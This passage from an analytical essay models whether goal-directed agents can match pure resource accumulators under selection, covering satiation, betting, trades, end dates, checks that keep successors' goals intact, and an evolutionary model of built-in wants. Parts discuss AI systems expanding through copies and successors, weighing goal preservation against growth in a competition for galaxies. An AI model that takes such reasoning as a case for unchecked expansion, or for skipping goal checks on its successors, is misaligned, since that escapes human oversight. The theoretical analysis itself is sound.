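
### What each difference would cost

Even if all four premises hold, they protect only the size of the builder's monument, and the builder can still lose nearly all of its share of total resources in reaching its goal. Whether a difference in behaviour matters to selection therefore depends on whether it slows an agent's growth. Foresight prevents this slowdown only if the agent has some further use for the growth.

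#### Stopping when it has enough

Suppose a builder and an accumulator each have 100 units of energy and can grow their stock by 5% a year, compounded continuously. The builder needs only 100 units, so it stops gathering more and holds its stock steady. After a century, the accumulator has about 14,800 units. The builder has lost nothing by its own standard, but its share of their combined energy has fallen from 50% to 0.7%.

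A builder with foresight would have reason to copy the accumulator only if it expected a larger stock to be useful, for example to defend the monument against a rival that might later tear it down. An agent that wanted exactly 100 units for their own sake would lose share just as fast as the builder, so selection here acts against having a satiation point, whether the agent wants resources as an end or as a means.

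#### Gambling or freezing near a target

Suppose 1,000 builders that need 100 units each have run out of time, and each stakes its last 50 units on a double-or-nothing bet that wins 40% of the time. About 400 of them finish with 100 units and 600 with nothing, so their total energy falls from 50,000 units to 40,000. A builder that notices the shortfall early enough can often wait instead of betting, since 50 units growing at 5% a year become 100 in about 14 years.

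Refusing good bets after reaching the target can harm growth just as much. An agent that stops betting falls far behind one that keeps making Kelly bets, but it may understand this and not want the extra energy. An agent that wants resources as an end, but only up to a threshold, would lose share in the same way.

The builder should copy the strategy of whichever rival grows fastest. That rival could be another builder rather than a terminal accumulator, since some accumulators invest too little or bet too much to grow quickly.

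#### Paying resources for progress

A builder that trades 1% of its energy to masons each year for monuments grows by 4% a year instead of 5%, and after a century it has 37% as much energy as it would have had. A terminal accumulator doesn't want monuments, so it avoids this loss. A builder with foresight makes such trades less often, because it refuses any that would get it less than the energy could build later. It will still accept a very good offer, and it will be right to do so.

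Trades can also favour the builder's goal. Suppose the builder gives its energy to an ally whose stock grows by 6% a year instead of 5%. The builder now has nothing, but after a century there is 2.7 times as much energy for monuments as there would have been. An accumulator that values only its own holdings would refuse. The transfer helped monument-building to spread if we count all the energy that serves a goal, rather than what each agent holds.

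#### Spending early under threat

Suppose 1,000 builders and 1,000 terminal accumulators each start with one unit of energy, under the same 5% growth and 8% hazard of seizure that earlier made it best for the builder to spend at once. After 20 years, the builders have 1,000 metres of monument and no energy, while about 200 accumulators have escaped seizure and have 2.7 units each. An observer who counted only energy would wrongly conclude that the builders had failed.

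Foresight removes this disadvantage if the danger is going to pass. If the builders expect 20 years of danger and then a century of safe growth, each unit they keep is worth about 81 units on average, even after allowing for the risk of seizure, so they should keep their energy and defend it as the accumulators do. If the danger will last, their foresight leads them to spend their energy.

#### Having an end date

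In year 1000 the builder will turn its stored energy into stone, and any agent that keeps gathering will then have more energy, however well the builder competed before. The same applies among builders, because a slightly more patient one may start building thousands of years later and keep its energy until then. If selection never ended, it would keep favouring later start dates, and would most favour a builder that never built anything.

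But the competition may end first. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and travellers from any one place can only ever reach those within some billions of light-years. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner that can defend it, the builder can use its resources to build without giving up any further territory. Until then, its plan to build may hardly slow it down. Suppose carrying the instruction to build later slows its ships by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years they fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is negligible compared with the effects of chance. In an endless universe with endless unclaimed matter, even this small delay would eventually decide the competition.

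So the end date need not affect who claims the galaxies, though it does affect who still has unused energy long afterwards. Rivals like the locust could change this result if burning galaxies made them faster than a builder could go without ruining its monument.

### The cost of successors that share a goal

An agent that expands for thousands of years has to act through copies it sends to distant stars, more capable successors it designs, and perhaps redesigned versions of itself. An agent that wants resources to build monuments gains nothing from a successor that takes over a galaxy and then loses interest in monuments, so it has to check what each successor wants before giving it power. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip this check, which lets it try riskier designs, send out more copies and start sooner.

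Suppose that without checks, 1% of successors in each generation stop wanting monuments, and no later generation recovers the goal. With careful checks, only 1 in 100,000 stops wanting them, but checking reduces the number of successors each generation makes by 0.5%. The table shows how many successors the original agent would be happy with, as a share of the number it could have had if it did no checks and didn't care what they wanted.

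| Generations | Builder that doesn't check | Builder that checks | Agent that accepts any successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 100% |

After a thousand generations, a builder that checks has about 150 times as many successors that want monuments as it would have had without checking. But the builder is still far behind the agent that doesn't need to check. Foresight can't remove this disadvantage, because a builder that skipped checking, as its rival does, would be giving its energy to agents that don't want monuments.

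This is the most serious difficulty for strategy-stealing, because it applies before the builder puts any resources toward its goal. Its severity depends on how many resources the checks take. Assadi gives several reasons why advanced AI systems might need few resources to preserve their goals. The systems need not age or die, they can be copied like other software, and error correction can protect stored information from damage. If a system's goals do drift, its owners may be able to restore an earlier version.

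These methods suit exact copies better than improved designs. A builder can compare a copy with the original, but a more capable successor is meant to differ, and nobody may know which differences affect what it wants. If the goal were stored in a separate part of the system, the builder could keep that part and improve everything else. But the new parts might interpret the old goal differently, or the system might have learned to pursue something that isn't stored in that part. A builder that refused every uncertain improvement would keep its goal but might lose the competition.

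Leaving new designs unchecked isn't always best for growth, because a lineage whose successors differ too much from their parents will lose whatever made the parents successful. Competition should therefore favour some intermediate degree of care, which may depend on the surroundings. A reckless agent can gain a lot by arriving early where plenty of matter is unclaimed, and the unfamiliar conditions there make new designs harder to check. Speed brings less where everything has an owner, so a careful agent may do better there.

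#### When terminal accumulators have to check too

A terminal accumulator avoids this handicap only if it doesn't care who holds the energy. One that values only its own holdings may be worse off than the builder. Suppose it sends a perfect copy to gather energy at another star. The copy also values only its own holdings, so it has a reason to keep the energy. A perfect copy of the builder has no such reason, because it wants the same monument as the builder. The accumulator therefore has to guard against perfect copies as well as those that have changed.

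It could avoid the problem if it regarded its copies as itself, as some of the language models trained by Hao and Ho did. It could also design successors that want the original agent to have energy. But then it would have to check that they kept this goal, as the builder has to check that its successors want monuments.

An accumulator that values energy no matter who has it would also lose out if its successor took up monument-building, since that would use the energy up. But it has less need to check its successors, because in competition those that spend their energy lose share to those that keep it. Competition would not remove a builder's successor that has forgotten about monuments but gathers just as well as before.

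The handicap thus falls on agents that care about something competition doesn't preserve, such as a monument or ownership by one particular agent. The more specific the goal, the more an agent has to check before accepting a successor. A builder content with any large structure could accept many successors that a builder with a detailed plan would have to reject.

### Wanting the right things or planning well

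An agent can keep up with its rivals because it wants the things that make it grow, or because it plans well enough to seek them for another reason. These are substitutes, so an agent with more of one needs less of the other. Suppose a collector returns nothing for 60 years and a great deal after that. An agent that values collectors only as a means and plans 50 years ahead won't build it, but an equally short-sighted agent that likes having collectors will. If the first agent could plan 500 years ahead, it would build the collector too, and liking collectors would no longer be an advantage.

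Selection should therefore change motives most while agents are short-sighted. How much they change depends on how many generations pass before agents learn to plan. If short-sighted builders leave 1% fewer copies per generation than short-sighted terminal accumulators, their share of the population falls only a little in ten generations, but after a thousand there may be no builders left to benefit from better planning.

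A slight concern for monuments could last much longer. If an agent puts a millionth of its growth in each generation into monuments and otherwise competes as hard as its rivals, it takes about 700,000 generations to fall to half their size. But an agent that cares this little about monuments will act on the concern only when doing so takes few resources. It will not protect a quarry during a war if that would take a tenth of its energy.

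An agent that aims at long-run power and plans well will keep enough in reserve to survive the next winter, because it has to survive to gain power later. One that plans badly could die before it gains that power, since selection favours agents that survive in the short term.

Rapid technological change also limits what selection can do. Assadi points out that practices that suit one level of technology may not have time to spread before the next level arrives. If progress slows, selection will have longer to work on the remaining practices. But by then agents may plan so well that their motives hardly affect how they compete, apart from the resources they use to keep those motives in their successors.

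### Why animals want food

Evolution has already produced agents that want the means to reproduction for their own sake. People enjoy food and sex, and usually don't pursue them only to have more descendants. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that evolution didn't simply make us want descendants and leave us to work out the rest because it can't easily give us an accurate understanding of how the world works. A small mutation can slightly increase an animal's liking for carrots, but it can't give the animal knowledge of vitamin A.

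In their model, an animal can accept or refuse an option, such as eating some food. Its chance of success, meaning that it survives to reproduce, is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. The animal receives a signal about each chance and has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth y in itself, so it eats if

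y + δ > 0

Here y is the strength of the built-in want. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that the best y for evolutionary success satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

This means the animal should be undecided exactly when the two options are equally good on average, given the information in its signals. If it already judges such cases correctly, the best y is zero, and the animal does best by caring only about success.

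In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is a random number from 0 to 1, which it treats as the true value. When the two options seem equal to the animal, eating is better by 1/6 on average. The best built-in want is y = 1/3. The first row of the table gives this animal's overall chance of success, and the second row gives the chance for an animal that knows the true value of q.

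| What the animal knows about not eating | No want for food | Want of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| The true chance of success | 55.6% | 50.0% |

A built-in want to eat helps an animal that can't tell when it should eat, but it harms a well-informed animal by making it eat even when eating is a mistake. Accurate information helps an animal more than any built-in want does. If a population became better informed, selection should weaken the want that it had previously strengthened.

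Whether an animal benefits from a built-in want depends on how well it judges close decisions. A slight want for food makes no difference to an animal that is already sure whether to eat. An animal could therefore be badly wrong about obvious cases and still gain nothing from a built-in want, as long as it judged the close ones correctly. Other things being equal, wants should be stronger when information is worse. People can choose not to blink for a few seconds, but the urge soon becomes overwhelming. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because we are unlikely to have good information that we should go without blinking.

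The model also explains why an agent's want for a resource might depend on whether the resource is within reach. Someone deciding whether to hunt may know a lot about the dangers of that particular trip. Someone looking at a steak has to judge whether famine is likely, which is much harder to learn from a few good years. It can therefore be useful to want food more strongly when it is already there than when it requires a hunt. An agent with a similar want for energy might seem to value it only as a means until an observer put some within reach.

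A built-in want can also make learning easier. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an argument by Robson (2001) that an animal has too few offspring to learn from them which foods are best, but it eats many meals, so it can learn faster if it finds certain nutrients rewarding in themselves. Similarly, a builder that will finish only one monument can't learn by trial and error which collectors helped it most, but it can learn which ones brought in energy.

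*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, explains the want for food as a way to combine two kinds of knowledge. Evolutionary history has established that food is good for animals, and each animal knows local facts, such as where the food is. If evolution builds in the want, the animal can make the best possible choice by using its local knowledge to satisfy it. On this account, even an animal that reasons perfectly needs the want if it doesn't know that food is good for it.

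The advantage would disappear for an agent that had both kinds of knowledge. A builder that could calculate what each unit of energy would build, and pass the calculation on to its successors, wouldn't need to like energy to gather enough of it. A liking for energy could also become harmful if conditions changed faster than the liking did. A liking that developed while energy was scarce might keep an agent gathering when it would do better to make copies or repair its defences.

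What counts as a means depends on what the competition rewards. If agents succeed by leaving copies, energy is a means, like food for an animal, and wanting too much of it can reduce the number of copies. If they succeed by holding energy, an agent that wants energy already wants what selection favours, like an animal that wants only offspring. A poor planner would then benefit from wanting things that help it get energy, such as collectors and territory, but a terminal accumulator that understood how to get energy would do better without those extra wants.
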